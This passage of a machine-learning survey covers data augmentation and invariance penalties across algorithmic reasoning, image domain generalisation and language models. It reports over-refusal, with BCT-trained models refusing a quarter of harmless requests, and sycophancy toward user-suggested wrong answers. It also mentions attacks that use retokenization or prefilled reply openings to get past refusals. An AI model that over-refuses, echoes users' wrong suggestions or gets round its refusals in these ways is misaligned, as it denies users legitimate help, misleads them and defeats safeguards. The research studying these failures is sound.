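| Insertion sort | 75.3% | 87.2% | 67.8% | 95.1% | 92.7% | 77.3% |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5% | 31.4% | 81.4% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 57.6% |
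| Floyd–Warshall | 46.5% | 46.3% | 57.4% | 71.4% | 72.2% | 40.8% |
| Bellman–Ford | 96.7% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 93.3% |
| Binary search | 74.6% | 50.4% | 86.7% | 87.5% | 89.7% | 93.2% |
| Average of all 17 | 78.9% | 80.4% | 85.4% | 92.3% | 93.0% | 83.2% |

The score on heapsort almost tripled. The scores on Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search fell by about one point or less, and the Bellman–Ford drop is within the noise between runs. Hint-ReLIC still made many errors on Floyd–Warshall, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, and on strongly connected components, groups of nodes that can all reach one another.

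### What caused the gains?

Reversed pointers alone raised the base network's average score over the 17 algorithms by about 1.5 points, and the new loss alone raised it by about 6, but together they raised it by 14. On insertion sort, the new loss without reversed pointers did worse than the base network. That result may be due to chance, because its standard error is 10.9 points.

On depth-first search, adding reversed pointers as extra hints alone raised the score from 39.7% to 100%, so Bevilacqua and colleagues did not apply their loss to it. The 100% that later comparisons attribute to Hint-ReLIC on this task therefore comes from the extra hints.

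Dropping the KL term, ReLIC's invariance penalty, lowered the average by only 0.7 points. The drop was largest on heapsort, at 5.8 points, while insertion sort did slightly better without the term. Bevilacqua and colleagues say their theory requires this term, so the theorem explains little of the improvement. Most of the gain from the loss came from the contrastive term, which also compares each input with an augmented version. No variant keeps the contrastive term without the augmentation, so the experiments do not show how much the larger inputs themselves contributed.

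The network without hints learns only from inputs and final answers, yet it scored four points higher on average than the base network, which also learns to predict hints. On heapsort, ignoring the hints gave more than half of Hint-ReLIC's gain, so the ordinary hint loss seems to have done harm there. If Hint-ReLIC replaces that loss, as the main text of the paper says, part of its gain may come from removing it. Still, Hint-ReLIC beat the network without hints by ten points on average, so hints can be useful. Binary search was one of two exceptions, but the difference of 3.5 points is only about one and a half times its standard error.

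### Better results without hints

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova improved the network without hints by having it compute intermediate values and feed them back at the next step, as a network trained on hints would. The training does not specify what those values should represent. They also removed the position values from tasks whose answer does not depend on them. These changes raised the sorting score to 90.7%. Previously it was between 68.5% and 81.3%, depending on the number of steps.

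They then added their contrastive loss on pairs of lists with the same relative order. This raised the score to 98.7%, above Hint-ReLIC's 92.7% to 95.2% on the four sorting algorithms. Without that loss, the standard error over five runs was 8.2 points, which suggests that at least one run went badly. The loss may have prevented such failures without improving the good runs much.

The same loss made almost no difference on minimum spanning trees. Hint-ReLIC scored higher on 10 of the 17 algorithms, including Floyd–Warshall, where the network without hints reached only 42.2%.

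### Restricting what the network can do

A loss can only encourage a network to ignore irrelevant items. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) instead changed the network so that irrelevant items have less opportunity to interfere.

They start from *attention*, in which a node scores its neighbours and adds up their messages, with weights proportional to the exponentials of the scores. If the relevant neighbour scores 5 points higher than each of the others, it receives 91% of the weight among 16 neighbours, 70% among 64 and 8% among 1,600. With *hard attention*, the node receives only the message from the highest-scoring neighbour, so the number of other neighbours makes no difference.

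The network also limits every node to a small, fixed set of states, such as visited and unvisited. It stores numbers, such as distances, separately and uses them only to choose between neighbours whose states rank equally.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained this discrete network with hints on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested it on six tasks. It solved every test graph without error, including those with 1,600 nodes. At that size, one standard network labelled 98.5% of nodes correctly in breadth-first search but got no graph completely right. On the 64-node test for Prim's algorithm, which finds a minimum spanning tree, the discrete network scored 100% and Hint-ReLIC scored 88.0%.

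The restrictions also make a proof possible. A node's next state depends only on its current state, the states of its links and a single message, all of which come from finite sets. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked every combination and confirmed that the attention selects neighbours as the algorithm requires. The trained network therefore executes the algorithm correctly on graphs of any size, if it runs for the right number of steps. This guarantee is much stronger than the one from Hint-ReLIC's theorem, which assumes invariance.

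But the network depends on detailed supervision. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained it on breadth-first search without hints, it never reached a perfect score, even on validation data. Mylonas and Spyropoulos found a similar dependence in a discrete network for insertion sort. They trained it on lists of 16 items and gave it the result of every comparison between neighbouring items. It sorted every test list of 64 and 128 items when training included an extra signal for when each item had reached its place, but without that signal it sorted no lists, even of length 16.

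### Networks that represent pairs

The highest recent averages across all 30 algorithms come from networks that store a vector for every pair of nodes. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) updates the vector for a pair (i, k) by combining those for (i, j) and (j, k) over every possible intermediate node j, similar to how Floyd–Warshall builds a path from two shorter ones. It averaged 96.6%, compared with 80.0% for Triplet-GMPNN and 82.9% for G-ForgetNet, a 2024 network whose only memory between steps is the predicted hints.

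FloydNet scored 100% on sorting and on Bellman–Ford, and over 95% on Floyd–Warshall, where Hint-ReLIC had reached 72.2%. Yu and colleagues also generated new data throughout training, so the architecture does not explain all of the improvement. With a fixed training set, the score on one string-matching task fell from 99% to 27%. Hints improved scores on only six of the 30 tasks, but the networks trained with hints had 8 layers and those trained without them had 32 to 80, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of hints.

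In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a single network of this kind on all 30 tasks without hints, and it scored 97.2%. Its lead over FloydNet is small, and earlier scores on the official test inputs had influenced its design.

Neither network learns from pairs of original and augmented inputs, so changes in architecture have overtaken Hint-ReLIC on this benchmark. Neither paper tests whether Hint-ReLIC's loss would improve the newer networks. Researchers still work on training objectives, but with other aims. For example, *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* trains the encoder to retain information about the algorithm's current state, whereas an invariance penalty trains a network to discard some of it.

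### An invariance by training and by design

Mohsenvand's experiments allow a more direct comparison between encouraging an invariance and building it in. One version of the network receives only the results of comparisons between the input's numbers, such as whether one is larger than another. Mohsenvand proves that replacing the numbers with others that give the same results cannot change the network's answer. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's pairs of lists encouraged the same invariance in sorting.

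To test this, Mohsenvand changed the numbers in ways that preserve the correct answer. None of the 5.3 million answers from the comparison-only networks changed. A network that received the numbers directly changed up to 636 of its 2,048 answers on Bellman–Ford.

Depth-first search is the closest comparison, because its answer depends on the order of the nodes' positions but not on their exact values. The benchmark's usual training data already include the augmentation of Ibarz and colleagues, which randomises those values while keeping their order. After this training, a network that received the position values was correct on every 64-node graph in the official test, but not on every 128-node graph. Squaring the values, which also keeps their order, changed up to 669 of its 2,048 answers, so augmentation had not made the network invariant to them. A network that could only compare positions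 was correct on every graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes.

The official test can miss such weaknesses because its Bellman–Ford problems need paths of only four to seven links, although the graphs have 64 nodes. Mohsenvand also tried a map of 250 towns, some of them 63 links from the start. The network that received the numbers directly got 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 pointers right in three training runs. The comparison-only network got every pointer right in all three of its runs, but it has the rule for adding up distances built in. Hint-ReLIC's score of 95.5% on Bellman–Ford therefore does not show that it would work on long paths.

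Mohsenvand ran only a small probe of one language model on CLRS-Text, a text version of CLRS-30. In a larger text experiment, the task was to decide whether one person is another's ancestor, given a list of statements about parents. Mohsenvand attached a comparison-only network to Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that read the individual sentences, and trained the network on lists of at most 16 statements. On lists of 1,000, the network answered every test question correctly, while the language model alone was right 44% of the time, no better than guessing. The network had help from separate procedures that matched the names and combined the language model's readings of sentences with the same wording.

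Building in an invariance can also remove information the task needs. To decide whether two line segments cross, a network has to multiply coordinates. The version that received the numbers scored 99.3%, while the comparison-only version stayed near chance at 44.3%, even when Mohsenvand added a product of coordinates as an extra input.

Altered inputs are still useful in this work, but as new training examples with their own answers. On strongly connected components, Mohsenvand's comparison-only network scored 90.0%. Most of its errors involved components with links coming in from outside at several nodes, which are rare in small training graphs. Mohsenvand changed 16-node graphs one link at a time, kept those on which three trained networks disagreed, and used them for half of a new training set. The score rose to 97.1%, close to the 98.2% from training on graphs designed by hand to contain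 such components. The alterations didn't have to preserve the original answer, because the algorithm can compute the correct answer for any altered graph.

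## How are augmentations chosen, and what happens when they are wrong?

No algorithm can check an altered photograph, so the modeller has to judge in advance which changes will leave the content alone and which of those will affect the style that will shift. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes augmentation as "feature removal" and says it should help in new domains if the practitioner is "lucky" enough to cancel the spurious correlations that vary between them. Ilse and colleagues tried to reduce this reliance on luck with an algorithm called *Select Data Augmentation* (SDA), which picks from a list of candidates by testing how well each one hides the domain, such as the country where a photograph was taken.

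### Choosing by what an augmentation hides

SDA needs images from at least two domains and a record of which image came from which. It has three steps:

1. Split the images from the training domains into a training set and a validation set.
2. For each candidate, train a classifier to predict the domain from augmented training images, and measure its accuracy on the validation set.
3. Average the accuracy over five runs. Keep the candidate with the lowest average, along with any other that lies within the standard error of the lowest.

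If an augmentation cuts the arrow from domain to style, the pixels should contain less information about the domain, so the domain classifier should be less accurate. The selection does not use the task labels.

The ten candidate augmentations are changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, as well as rotation, shifting, scaling, shearing, and vertical and horizontal flips. On rotated MNIST, where the domains are handwritten digits turned by 0°, 30°, 60° or 90°, the domain classifier was right 65% of the time under random rotation and at least 88% of the time under every other candidate. SDA can also choose an augmentation's range. With training angles of 30°, 60° and 90°, the classifier was right 93% of the time under random rotations of up to 15° either way, and 52% of the time under rotations by any angle.

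After selecting the augmentations, Ilse and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers by ERM on the augmented images, with no invariance penalty. The table gives accuracy on domains held out from training.

| Dataset | ERM | Best competing method | ERM with SDA's choice | ERM with all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 85.7% | 88.3% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Coloured MNIST | 17.1% | 68.7% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
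| PACS | 67.1% | 73.4% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

On the rotated digits, almost all of the gain came when the held-out angle was 0° or 90°, outside the range of the training angles. ERM already scored about 94% on the two angles in between. On Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits, the 74.1% accuracy is close to the 75% limit for any classifier that ignores colour. SDA chose the hue and shifting augmentations there using only the training domains, whereas the competing methods' settings had been tuned on the test domain.

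On PACS, SDA chose the four colour changes. The largest gain was on sketches, from 54.1% to 72.2%, which makes sense because the sketches are black lines on white and a model that relies on colour has nothing to work with. On cartoons and photographs, several other methods did better. (These figures are not comparable with those for RICE, where ERM alone did much better.)

### What the domain classifier misses

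An augmentation that turned every image black would reduce the domain classifier to chance accuracy, so SDA would rank it first. Ilse and colleagues avoid this by limiting the range of each candidate so that none can erase an image. The list of candidates therefore depends on prior knowledge, because SDA only selects among ten kinds of change that someone has already judged to be probably harmless within these ranges.

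Milder damage to the content can also improve an augmentation's score, because the content helps predict the domain whenever domain and target are correlated. In the invented case with two countries, a classifier can identify the country from the landscape 90% of the time. If an augmentation sets the landscape by coin toss, the classifier can still identify the country from the animal's shape 70% of the time, since cow-like shapes appear in 70% of one country's photographs and 30% of the other's. An augmentation that also scrambled the shapes would lower this to 50%, and SDA would rank it higher.

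Ilse and colleagues make the general argument in their appendix, against methods that learn representations with no information about the domain. If the representations have the same distribution in both countries, any classifier that uses them must predict "cow" equally often in both. But cows make up 90% of the animals in one country and 10% in the other, so the classifier's average error is at least 40%, compared with 25% for one that uses shape. A list of mild candidates stays well away from this extreme, but the lowest possible domain accuracy is still the wrong goal.

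On two of the three datasets, the candidates' scores also barely differ. For the coloured digits, domain accuracy was between 50.0% and 50.4% with all ten augmentations. Even a perfect domain classifier could reach only 52.5% without augmentation, because the two training domains differ only in how often colour agrees with the label (80% or 90% of the time), and the classifier does not receive the label. Hue, the only candidate that directly randomises a digit's colour, was selected with a score of 50.0006%, while rotation was not selected with a score of 50.0024%.

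For PACS, the scores ranged from 96.0% to 97.0%, so the domain was almost as easy to recognise under the chosen augmentations as under the rejected ones. Ilse and colleagues also pooled the scores from four experiments that each held out a different domain, so images from every test domain influenced the choice. The chosen augmentations clearly worked, but only the rotated digits provide good evidence that the algorithm can find them.

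### Missed style and damaged content

Applying all ten augmentations at once, without any selection, gave worse results than plain ERM on the rotated digits and on PACS (last column of the table). Ilse and colleagues suggest that some combinations destroy the content. Rotation alone greatly reduced accuracy on PACS, perhaps because it prevents a model from using the fact that animals and people are usually upright. An augmentation can therefore remove evidence for a label even when the label stays correct, as it does for a rotated elephant.

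An augmentation can therefore go wrong by missing part of the style or by disturbing the content. Ilse and colleagues separated these errors in a simulation with five style and five content dimensions. A hidden confounder correlates style with the target in the training data but not in the test data. A linear regression predicts the sum of five target variables, and the augmentation adds random numbers between −10 and 10 to some of the dimensions.

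Adding noise to all five style dimensions and none to the content produced a test error that matched that of a regression given only the content. Adding noise to the content raised the error. But augmentation still beat ERM on the original data as long as it covered at least three style dimensions, in some cases even when it also added noise to the content. Ilse and colleagues call this perhaps their most surprising result.

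In the earlier linear example, Y = X₁ + η, the style X₂ is kη plus noise, and k is 1 in training. If the modeller mistakenly adds noise of variance 1 to the content X₁, least squares gives X₁ a weight of ½ instead of 1, which adds 0.25 to the error on clean inputs. The table combines this mistake with different treatments of the style.

| Augmentation | k = 1 | k = 0 | k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
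| Noise on content only | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| Style partly randomised (noise of variance 2) | 0.63 | 1.06 | 1.63 |
| Style partly randomised, noise on content | 0.88 | 1.31 | 1.88 |
| Style fully randomised | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Style fully randomised, noise on content | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Damaged content adds the same 0.25 to the error for every k, while the error from relying on leftover style grows as the association moves away from its training value. An augmentation with both faults has lower error than ERM when the association reverses (1.88 against 2.50), but slightly higher error when the association vanishes. So a flawed augmentation is worth using if the modeller expects a large shift and the damage is small.

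*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* draws a similar distinction. In its model, having all the transformations that preserve content is sufficient for generalisation but not necessary, whereas no predictor can generalise from a representation that has lost information about the content. Lower accuracy on the training domains is an ambiguous sign of such a loss. In the invented case, correctly randomising the landscape lowers training accuracy from 82% to 75%, and a modeller could not tell from those two numbers alone whether the augmentation had removed a spurious clue or a real one.

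An augmentation can produce unrealistic images without doing harm. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) describes a test in which every image is a rotated copy of some base image, and the task is to identify that base image. Flipping and cropping produce images that rotation cannot, yet both improved accuracy, and cropping improved it greatly. The test images varied in the same way as the training images, so the result shows that unrealistic images can help a network learn from limited data, but it does not show whether they can break a spurious association.

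Some popular augmentations preserve such an association however much they alter the picture. CutMix, for example, builds a new image from patches of others. Reddy and colleagues point out that each patch keeps its original combination of shape and colours, so the two remain associated. They propose measuring confounding between two features as twice their *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. For animal and landscape in the pooled photographs, this comes to 0.64 bits, and it would be zero if a coin toss decided the landscape. This measure captures the harmful correlation more directly than SDA's domain accuracy does, but it requires a record of the features.

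### Sparing the useful part of the background

SDA's criterion treats everything that varies between domains as style. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, the source of the earlier counterexample about habitats, analyses when this is a mistake. It distinguishes three kinds of augmentation:

- *Generic* augmentations, such as flips, change features that are much the same in every domain.
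- *Domain-invariant* augmentations randomise every feature that differs between domains.
- *Targeted* augmentations randomise only those differences that do not help to predict the target in new domains.

The analysis concerns coincidences that arise when there are few domains. If only a handful of cameras have recorded elephants, a detail of the scenery, such as a pair of trees, may happen to correlate with elephants. Adding more cameras will remove the coincidence, but taking more photographs with the same cameras will not.

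In the paper's linear model, let D be the number of training domains and p the number of features that differ between domains. Let B be the extra error from ignoring all of those features, including the useful ones. With unlimited data from each domain, the expected error above that of the best possible model is

- at least B(1 − D/p) with generic augmentation or none, if D is less than p;
- exactly B with domain-invariant augmentation, however many domains there are;
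- at most of the order of (log D)/D with targeted augmentation, once D is large compared with the number of useful features.

The paper's simulations use 505 features, only five of which are useful. With 50 training domains, a model without augmentation has an excess error of at least 0.90B, so it gains little from the useful features. Targeted augmentation leaves only five features to learn about, and 50 domains provide far more information about five features than about 505.

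Two experiments compare targeted augmentation with a version that ignores habitat. For camera traps, the targeted version is the earlier method of matching backgrounds to species. For birdsong, it pastes a call only onto recordings from the same region. Both experiments use macro F1 as the score, which gives rare and common species equal weight.

| Task, tested on new cameras or microphones | No augmentation | Any background | Matching background |
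|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 30.2% | 34.7% | 36.5% |
| Birds in sound recordings | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.8% |

Erasing the habitat was a mistake, but a smaller one than leaving the backgrounds unchanged. Targeted augmentation also helps less when the model is more robust to begin with. With CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions, it raised the camera-trap score from 43.5% to 45.5%. On the tissue slides, where randomising the stain had brought a large improvement, it raised CLIP's score at unseen hospitals only from 96.0% to 97.1%.

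### Asking a generator for the intervention

Shifting an image's hue takes a line of code, but no simple formula turns a cartoon into a photograph. RICE used a separate translation network, trained for each pair of styles. In *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022) instead used Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose generator that makes or edits images to match a written description. Given a cartoon of an elephant and the prompt "a sketch of an elephant", it redraws the cartoon as a sketch. They trained classifiers by ERM on the original and edited images together.

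Each classifier was trained on one domain and tested on all the others. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy was 54.8% with ERM, 55.9% with the best of ten conventional augmentation methods, and 61.0% with images edited using the simplest prompts. On PACS, the figures were 62.0%, 68.9% and 76.4%. More elaborate prompts helped on only one benchmark, where the domain names were too vague to describe the domains.

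The comparison is not quite fair, because Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast collection of web images that probably included many like the test images. To test whether this mattered, Yuan and colleagues repeated the PACS experiment without generating any images in the style of the test domain. Accuracy was 76.0%, almost as high as before. When the test domain was sketches, for example, this control excluded generated sketches, but the generator could still use what it had learned about how elephants look in many other styles. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, objects to a similar practice, adding real images to the training data, because it avoids the problem the benchmarks are meant to pose.

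Two other results suggest that part of the gain comes from outside data. Generating images from the prompt alone often worked better than editing training images. Retrieving images from Stable Diffusion's training collection with the same prompts worked best on one benchmark and nearly as well as generation on PACS. Neither kind of image is a counterfactual version of a training image, so an invariance penalty could not use it.

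Retrieval was less effective against a known spurious feature, where it did worse than most of the generative methods. When the feature is known, the modeller can name it in the prompt for a generative model. For example, to break a correlation between hair colour and gender in portraits, Yuan and colleagues asked for random combinations of the two, and the classifier then relied less on the correlation. PixMix, which blends images with fractals, increased this bias relative to ERM. A method that reduces reliance on one spurious feature may have no effect on reliance on another, or may increase it.

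Generators are weakest on images unlike those they learned from, which is often where a modeller most needs help:

- *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) tested several methods with 20 real photographs for each of 345 classes. Accuracy improved on unseen styles such as paintings, but only to a limited extent on quick line drawings, probably because the generator produces few images like them.
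- *Free-Lunch Augmentation by Revisiting Diffusion-Based Data Generation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) compared three generators with simple flips, using a measure of similarity between networks' internal representations. The similarity stayed about the same across domains for flips but fell sharply for the generators in distant ones. The paper's hypothesis is that a generator cannot tell noise from useful detail in unfamiliar images and fills in guesses from its training.

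Mao and colleagues noted that a generator can also reproduce the correlation that the modeller wants to remove. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) describes the same problem in diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion. Some existing remedies need a complete causal graph, and others require retraining the generator for each target distribution.

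### Learning the augmentation from the data

In 2021, Ilse and colleagues knew of no method that could learn symmetries from observed data alone, and they acknowledged that needing a hand-made list of transformations was a limitation of their approach. Later methods learn at least part of the augmentation. InstaAug learns how far to apply given transformations to each input. *LieAugmenter* (2025) learns the transformations themselves, together with the predictor, so it does not need a list. The modeller can inspect what it has learned because it represents the transformations as symmetries rather than as an opaque network.

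However, a symmetry that holds in the training data may not be the one a modeller needs under a shift. Recolouring the ground in the invented photographs lowers training accuracy, because colour is informative there. A method that looks for changes with no effect on prediction would therefore leave the colour alone, and might find only that mirroring a cow makes no difference. Mitrovic and colleagues noted that the data do not distinguish content from style, which is also a problem for learning an augmentation from its effect on the training loss. Separating the two would require data from several domains or outside knowledge.

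### When the editor guesses the context

Even an editor who knows exactly which feature to change can introduce a bias. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) study editors that guess the most likely circumstances behind an input and then alter the input as if the guess were right. They call such an editor, whether a person or a program, a *context-guessing machine*.

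In their example, the task is to predict whether a product review is helpful, and the reviewer's opinion of the product is the style. Nine reviewers in ten are straightforward and write in a positive tone if they like the product and a negative tone if they don't. One in ten is sarcastic and writes in a positive tone about a product they dislike and a neutral tone about one they like. Half of all reviewers like the product.

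Given a positive review, the editor assumes that the writer liked the product, which is true 90% of the time, and writes a negative version. A model trained on this pair learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike. But if the writer was sarcastic, changing their opinion would have produced a neutral review, which the editor never considers. Mouli and colleagues conclude that the model may still respond differently to a neutral tone.

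The example is weaker than they suggest, because the editor also processes the neutral reviews. Only a sarcastic writer produces a neutral review, so the editor would guess the context correctly and create a positive version, which supplies the missing link. That link is still missing if the training data contain no neutral review with the same content, which is quite possible when only 5% of reviews are neutral. Their general theorem, that guessing the context never imposes more invariance than considering every context, does not depend on this example. The proof includes a linear case where guessing imposes strictly less. They propose generating versions for all the likely contexts, for instance by suggesting several to a human editor.

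### Shifts that nobody can simulate

Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, make two objections to relying on augmentation alone. First, the modeller has to know that a shift exists and how to simulate it, which they consider rare in practice. Their example is Camelyon17, the earlier collection of tissue slides. A program can imitate the differences in stain between hospitals, but the patients also differ in age and other illnesses. Nobody can identify those differences without further records, or edit a slide to reproduce them. Second, augmentation gives no "guarantees", because it only adds examples, and the model may not learn the invariance from them.

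An invariance penalty addresses much of the second objection, at least for the changes that the augmentation covers. Carvalho and colleagues themselves suggest combining the two, using augmentation to create new environments or more data for existing ones.

The first objection is harder to answer, because an augmentation can't guarantee anything about differences it does not touch. On Camelyon17, however, randomising only the stain worked very well at unseen hospitals, even though it ignored the patients' ages and illnesses. An incomplete simulation can therefore still remove most of the error if it happens to cover the main cause.

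Carvalho and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't require anyone to describe the shift. They train models to detect abnormal images after seeing only normal ones, and penalise differences between hospitals in the distribution of the representations. On Camelyon17, the penalty improved the AUC by 2 to 8% at new hospitals. But the method needs labelled data from at least two hospitals, and it cannot detect differences that do not appear between them. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* likewise argues that with few training domains, nobody can verify the conditions that would guarantee success for any approach it considers.

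Researchers have to learn partly by experiment which shifts augmentation can handle. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected four datasets with naturally occurring shifts, including changes in artistic style, blur, camera and location. They found that, contrary to earlier claims, artificial augmentation can improve accuracy on real shifts. Some methods consistently helped with shifts in texture and fine detail, which image edits can imitate fairly well, but did not help when the photographs came from a different part of the world.

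## Does the method work for language models?

In text, style can be an author's habits, the source of a document, the wording of a question, or an opinion that the user mentions before asking about a fact. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, add the length of a prompt and irrelevant facts about the user to this list. But they also note that language models owe much of their power to inferring who the user is and responding accordingly. The same sentence can therefore be style for one question and content for another. If a user mentions being a nurse, that should not change the model's answer about the boiling point of water, but it may change the best way to explain a prescription.

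A program can rotate an image of a digit or pad a list by a fixed rule, but no such rule exists for rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. Even a small edit can change it. For example, "patient denies chest pain" reports what the patient said, while "no chest pain" states that the patient has none.

One exception is the way a model divides text into *tokens*, the chunks of characters it processes. The same text can be split in very many ways, but a model is normally trained on only one of them. A different split leaves every character in place, so it is an exactly valid augmentation. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf and Kudriashov, 2026) reports that a different split can still change a model's response, and that attackers can use this to get round refusals. Training models from three families to respond alike to different splits made them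 more resistant to such attacks, but somewhat reduced their benchmark accuracy.

### Rewriting a note as another caregiver would

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, model text with an explicit causal graph. In their main example, a classifier predicts a patient's condition from hospital notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style becomes a clue to the condition. In the graph, the condition determines the content, and the content and the caregiver together produce the note. The dataset records who wrote each note, but the content is hidden.

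Feder and colleagues assume that each note determines its content and that only the assignment of caregivers to conditions can change. They consider a population in which the caregiver is independent of the condition, and prove that the best classifier for that population is minimax optimal and has the same error rate under every assignment. The result resembles Theorem 1 in the theory behind RICE, except that here the target causes the content, so the frequency of each condition must stay fixed.

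Imitating that population requires the notes that other caregivers would have written about the same patient. A language model that is only asked to imitate a caregiver can change the content of a note. For example, if the caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, the model may invent a reading. Feder and colleagues therefore use other records, such as medications and laboratory results. They assume, without being able to confirm it from the data, that among patients with the same records, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what any given caregiver would have written.

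Their method for hospital notes works on vectors that represent the text. Suppose patient i had the same caregiver throughout, while a similar patient j began with that caregiver but had a discharge summary by caregiver B. The estimated summary of patient i by caregiver B is

x̂ᵢ(B) = xᵢ,pre + (xⱼ − xⱼ,pre),

where "pre" marks the earlier note. If patient j's vector went from (1, 5) to (3, 4) and patient i's earlier note is (2, 5), the estimate is (4, 4). This assumes that a change of caregiver has the same effect on all patients with matching records. If patient j also became sicker between the two notes, the estimate includes some of that illness.

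Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on notes from MIMIC-III, a large hospital database, and tested them on data from elsewhere. Compared with ordinary training, the augmentation raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8. It also beat IRM (an invariance penalty) and reweighting, which gives more weight to rare combinations of caregiver and condition. It did not help on notes like the training data. The test involved new caregivers, while the theorem covers only new assignments of the same caregivers.

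Researchers used a language model to rewrite each restaurant review in the style of matched examples. The style was whether a review mentioned the food, and in one version of the data they set its correlation with the rating to 0.72. A comment about food usually includes an opinion of it, which is content, so they matched reviews on both their food and overall ratings.

| Training | Accuracy, original reviews | Accuracy, with the spurious correlation |
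|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 85% | 64% |
| Reweighting | 84% | 68% |
| Extra reviews from a language model, without matching | 80% | 62% |
| Counterfactual rewriting | 84% | 75% |

Extra text from a language model lowered accuracy in both tests, so the gain did not come from having more examples.

### Edits that change the answer

Editors can also do the reverse, changing the content and leaving the rest. Kaushik and colleagues proposed this in 2019, using crowdworkers as editors. An editor might change "a gripping film" to "a dull film" and the label from positive to negative. The rest of the review then appears once with each label. If 80% of horror reviews were negative before, exactly half are negative once every review has an edited partner, so the genre no longer predicts the label.

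These edits do not always help, a problem that Joshi and He examine in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021). One possible cause is that the edits also teach a model to ignore useful clues that the editor overlooks. Suppose a reviewer also mentions staying for the credits, which people usually do when they like a film. If the editor changes only the adjective, this clue appears equally often with both labels, and a model trained on the pairs learns to ignore it.

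*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested human-edited examples on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Adding them improved generalisation, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples, and sometimes made models less robust on difficult examples. The improvement went along with a greater variety of word sequences, so the approach in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) looks promising. It uses a language model to make larger changes than a minimal edit, and in its experiments this helped classify sentiment in new domains.

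### Training a model to ignore a cue

Researchers can often intervene on prompts directly. Adding "I think the answer is B" to a question produces exactly what a user with that opinion might have typed, and the original question is available for comparison. *Consistency training* uses such pairs of prompts to teach a model to respond as if the added text, or *cue*, were absent. The consistency training papers described here share the approach of altering the input and keeping the answer, but they provide no causal graph and no guarantee under distribution shift.

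Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced BCT, the output-matching method that Irpan and colleagues later tested, in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses. In each prompt, the user suggested a randomly chosen answer. The response was the model's own answer to the same question without the suggestion, and half of the responses included its reasoning. Before this training, suggesting a wrong answer made the model choose it 23 percentage points more often on new tasks. BCT reduced this effect to 3 points, while fine-tuning on the same kind of answers without suggestions in the prompts reduced it only to 16.

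Irpan and colleagues compared BCT with their method *activation consistency training* (ACT), which penalizes differences between internal activations. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are below.

| Measure | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided a wrong answer that the user suggested | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Complied with harmful requests in disguise | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
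| Answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

BCT stopped nearly all the harmful responses, but the model also refused a quarter of the harmless requests. Sycophancy improved only a little because this model was already fairly resistant to it. For Gemma 3 27B, the first measure rose from 67.8% to 79.5% with BCT and 80.1% with ACT.

Training a model to match outputs does not make its activations match. In a smaller Gemma model, BCT increased the distance between activations on the two prompts, while ACT barely reduced BCT's loss. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two methods that match other internal quantities. One matches attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Both methods shifted the network's activations in the same direction as ACT, while BCT shifted them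 in a different direction. Only BCT worked against attacks that supply the opening words of the model's reply. The other methods compare the parts that two prompts have in common, which helps little when the problem is in the reply.

BCT trains on answers that the model wrote beforehand. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model answer the prompt with the cue during training, and penalise each token yₜ of that answer by

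log π(yₜ | earlier tokens, prompt with cue) − log π₀(yₜ | earlier tokens, plain prompt),

where π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the original. Averaged over the model's answers, this is a KL divergence, so the method is an invariance penalty on outputs. Across three models, it lowered the rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. It also largely avoided BCT's side effects, which included a 28-point drop on a mathematics benchmark.

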